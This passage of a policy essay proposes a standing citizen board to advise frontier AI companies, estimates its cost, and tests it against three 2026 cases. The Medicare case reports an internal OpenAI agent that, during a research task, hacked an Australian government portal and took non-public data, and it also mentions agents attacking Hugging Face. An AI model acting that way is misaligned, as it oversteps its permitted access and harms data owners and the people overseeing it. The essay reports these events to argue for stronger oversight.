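| Publication | The company cannot veto a report; an outside arbiter settles disputes over secrets | The Alaskan council could publish an estimate of leaked vapor that Alyeska rejected |

A legal basis is the hardest part to get because no law provides one. Congress could make funding a board a condition of release under the MONITOR Act. Without a law, a company could sign a contract and put several years of money into an irrevocable trust. This would protect the board from a sudden funding cut, but the company could let the arrangement end when the money ran out.

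The board would be a nonprofit corporation rather than a federal advisory committee, because FACA would give an agency control over its members and agenda. Someone would still have to check that it represented the public. In Alaska the Coast Guard does this, and its *Application for Recertification of Prince William Sound Regional Citizens’ Advisory Council* (2026) drew 70 public comments. An AI board could go through a similar review every three years, preferably by an agency that doesn't also regulate the company.

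The law would name the kinds of organization that get seats, as the Oil Pollution Act does, and let groups of each kind agree on a nominee. Sensible choices would include unions, consumer groups, hospitals, small utilities, civil liberties groups, and the volunteers who maintain widely used free software. Two seats could go to groups from other countries. These members would agree on little, but the board could still work. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council's *Minutes Annual Board Meeting* (2026) show business and environmental representatives at the same meeting.

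Members chosen by lottery would need pay, because otherwise mostly retired or well-off people could afford to serve. The board members from the organizations would give the lottery members allies in any long dispute with the company.

The clearances create a new risk because the government could refuse one to a critic, much as DOE could hold up appointments at Hanford. Under this design, a member without a clearance would still have a full vote on the board and would need only a confidentiality agreement to see the company's ordinary trade secrets. But a hostile government could keep critics off the cleared panel, and members from abroad would probably not be admitted.

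*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, proposes a register of decisions in which officials may classify a record's contents but not its existence. This rule would limit the damage because the full board would know that the company had completed, say, a test of hacking ability on a certain date, even if only the cleared members could read the results. The others could ask why the company had withheld the results and whether their expert thought the public summary was fair.

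The person who made a decision should sign the company's answer to the board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 companies and found that in most cases the chief executive still had wide discretion over whether to go ahead. The board would learn little about the chief executive's reasons from a reply written by public relations staff.

### What it would cost

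DOE's budget of about $360,000 for each local board would hardly pay for one senior AI researcher. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council in Alaska is a better guide to costs. Its *Financial Statements* show that it spent $4.31 million in the year to June 2025. Salaries took $2.34 million, or about $138,000 for each of its 17 staff, and contracts and professional services took another $900,000. Some regular work is fairly cheap. The council set aside $80,000 to review spill plans in the 2027 budget year.

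The estimate below starts from those figures. The experts' pay is a guess, and it matters more than any other number in the table.

| Item | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six general staff | $140,000 each, close to the Alaskan average | $0.84 million |
| Six technical experts | $350,000 each (assumed) | $2.10 million |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 11 percent of salaries, as in Alaska | $0.32 million |
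| Outside studies | One about as large as the Rocky Flats review, and several small ones | $1.50 million |
| Pay for 24 members | 30 days each at $300 a day (assumed) | $0.22 million |
| Travel and meetings | The Alaskan council's $286,000, plus more for longer trips | $0.40 million |
| Office, audit and insurance | Close to the Alaskan council's costs | $0.45 million |
| Lottery, lawyers and a secure room | Assumed | $0.60 million |
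| Total | | $6.43 million |

The board would cost about one and a half times as much as the Alaskan council and nearly 18 times as much as a typical DOE board. If the experts cost $700,000 each, the total would rise to almost $8.8 million. Separate boards for five companies would cost about $32 million at the lower figure, though they could share some experts.

A frontier company could afford this, since the cost is roughly 3 percent of what Anthropic expects to spend each year on its evaluation work with Accenture. A company would have more reason to object to the board's access and its right to publish.

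### Claude Mythos Preview: a decision within weeks

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack computer systems. The organizations were supposed to use it to secure their software before others could use similar models to attack it. An ordinary citizen board would probably have heard about this decision when everyone else did.

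A board that meets eight times a year, as Hanford's did in 1998, meets about every 46 days. If a 30-day review begins on a random day, the chance that a meeting falls within it is about two in three. If the staff need ten days to prepare and the company needs five days to answer, the board has to meet between the tenth and twenty-fifth days, and the chance of that is about one in three.

Real boards have met less regularly. Hanford's board met on May 7, 2025, and a briefing from the Hanford Field Office (2025) listed the board's next full meeting for August 13. That gap of 98 days was long enough for three consecutive 30-day reviews.

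The illustrative board would need a small group on call. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a proposal for governing advanced AI through citizen juries, similarly suggests several panels that can reconvene quickly, including one for safety. Here the five cleared members could do the job:

- On day 1, Anthropic tells the board that it plans to release the model to outside organizations.
- By day 8, the board's experts have read the test results and questioned the people who did the tests.
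- On day 10, the five members meet, and they send written advice two days later.
- By day 17, Anthropic has to reply, which leaves 13 days to change the plan.

In April, Anthropic had no legal duty to give anyone 30 days' notice, and the federal review of up to 30 days came only with the June order. The timetable therefore depends on the board's own right to notice. Members would also have to keep a secret that could move share prices, so they would need strict rules against trading on it.

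The panel would probably have agreed with the decision to restrict the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but left open how much better it was at finding them. Since specialists were still uncertain in June, five citizens could not have settled the matter in April and would have had to rely on their experts.

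The panel could have contributed more on who got access. A company that chooses who can use such a model first also chooses whose software stays exposed for longer. Members from hospitals and small utilities would have had a strong reason to ask whether organizations like theirs were on the list. They could also have asked Anthropic to say publicly what would have to happen before it let more people use the model.

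The full board would have had a better chance to advise on the next release, two months later. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The board would probably have had at least one regular meeting between the two releases, and could have discussed how many harmless requests people would accept having sent to the weaker model in exchange for better protection. That trade-off is similar to the one between accuracy and explanation, which British citizens' juries handled well.

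### The Medicare breach: a company that waited

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages the government later released. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in California), the agent hacked into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

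The board could not have caught the incident as it happened, because OpenAI did not notice it for nearly two months. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing these runs because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. It used an address for security tips from the public. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

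Under the illustrative rules, OpenAI would have had to tell the board by August 15. The on-call members could have asked that day whether Australia knew. If they had sent urgent advice on August 16, OpenAI's answer would have been due on August 21, almost three weeks before it sent the email. The members would not have needed to understand the software flaw to see that the software's owner should be told.

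The board could not have published the details immediately, because that would have shown other attackers how to get in. It could have sent a copy of its advice to a regulator and announced that a serious incident had occurred without saying where. A company also finds it harder to keep postponing the notice when an outsider knows about the breach. But OpenAI might still have insisted on finishing its investigation first, and the board would have had no power to stop it.

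Some of the delay was on the Australian side. Services Australia found the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. The panel might have suggested a phone call instead of a message to a public inbox, but it could have done little about delays inside the Australian government.

A firm legal deadline would have dealt with OpenAI's delay more simply than a board. New York's 72-hour rule had not yet taken effect, and it requires reports to the state rather than to a victim overseas. The board would have been more useful afterward, to ask why an agent without normal safeguards had access to the internet and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. The emails and messages became public only in late November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. A board with a right to see the company's records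 could have begun its own review in September.

### An automated researcher: eighteen months to decide

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is about 18 months, or 12 regular board meetings, so the slow pace of a volunteer board would matter much less here. The decision also raises the question of how much risk people should accept for faster progress, which experts can't settle alone.

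The board would start with some public evidence. OpenAI's June plan for federal rules reported "early signs" of AI speeding up its own development. In November, the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents had completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

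An average like this can hide the details that matter most for safety. The board's experts could ask which tasks still needed a person, how often people caught the agents' mistakes, and whether the agents helped design the tests for their own successors. They could also recalculate OpenAI's estimates under different assumptions, as the citizens' scientists did at Rocky Flats. The Rocky Flats review took about 18 months, so this one would have to be narrower. If the board spent its first three meetings learning and then commissioned a six-month study, it could give its main advice in the autumn of 2027, with several months to spare.

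The board's advice would probably most affect the conditions for going ahead. The board could ask OpenAI to decide beforehand which results would make it pause, how much of the agents' work people must check, and who could stop a training run without the chief executive's approval. OpenAI would find it harder to relax these conditions quietly if it had explained them to the board in writing.

If managers refused its advice, the board could also take it to the company's directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that OpenAI's framework gives a committee of its directors a view of the safety process and lets the directors reverse a decision. A citizen board could write to that committee and publish the letter. The directors might still side with management, but they would know that the public had read the letter.

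The board's charter would have to let it question the goal as well as the safeguards. Otherwise it could end up as confined as the board at Los Alamos. OpenAI could reasonably object that 24 people should not set a private company's strategy. The board's advice would not be binding, so its members could not set strategy, but they could say publicly that they thought the goal was a mistake.

Competition is a harder problem. OpenAI could agree with the board's advice and still refuse to slow down because its rivals would not. This is Landemore and Tang's stag hunt, and a board that watches only one company can't assure that company that the others are holding back. The board could recommend that OpenAI publicly commit to slowing down if named rivals did the same. If each of those rivals had a similar board, the boards could compare what they had seen. Getting several companies to keep such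 a promise would probably still take a regulator.

### Other ways to spend $6.4 million

DOE pays about $141,000 for each federal employee who supports its boards, so the same money could pay for roughly 45 officials at a regulator, or about 16 if they all earned as much as the board's technical experts. A regulator with legal power would have had more force in all three cases. It could have set conditions on Mythos, fined a company for reporting a breach late, or limited how fast OpenAI automated its research. But Congress would have to grant those powers first, and extra staff are much less useful without them.

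A board would still be useful alongside a strong regulator, because it can object when the regulator falls behind or becomes too friendly, as some people near Rocky Flats thought their regulator had. But if Congress would fund only one, the regulator would be the better choice, because the board's advice has more effect when someone can act on it.

The money could instead pay for about 16 more embedded assessors, about six times the size of the team that produced METR's November assessment of Anthropic. They would be better than the board at finding out what Mythos could do or how much of OpenAI's research its agents were doing, but they could not settle how much risk the public should accept.

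One-off assemblies would involve more people. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A national version with 100 people might cost about $1 million: $180,000 for six days' pay at the same rate, $450,000 for three trips per person, and the rest for recruitment, experts and facilitators. The board's budget could therefore pay for about six assemblies a year, with 600 participants.

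These assemblies could show what the public thinks about automated research better than 24 board members could. They would not have helped with the Medicare breach, because nobody would have been on duty in August. They would also have disbanded before anyone could tell whether the company had followed their advice. A standing board could pay for an assembly every year or two out of its $1.5 million for outside studies, and have its own staff check what the company did with the results.
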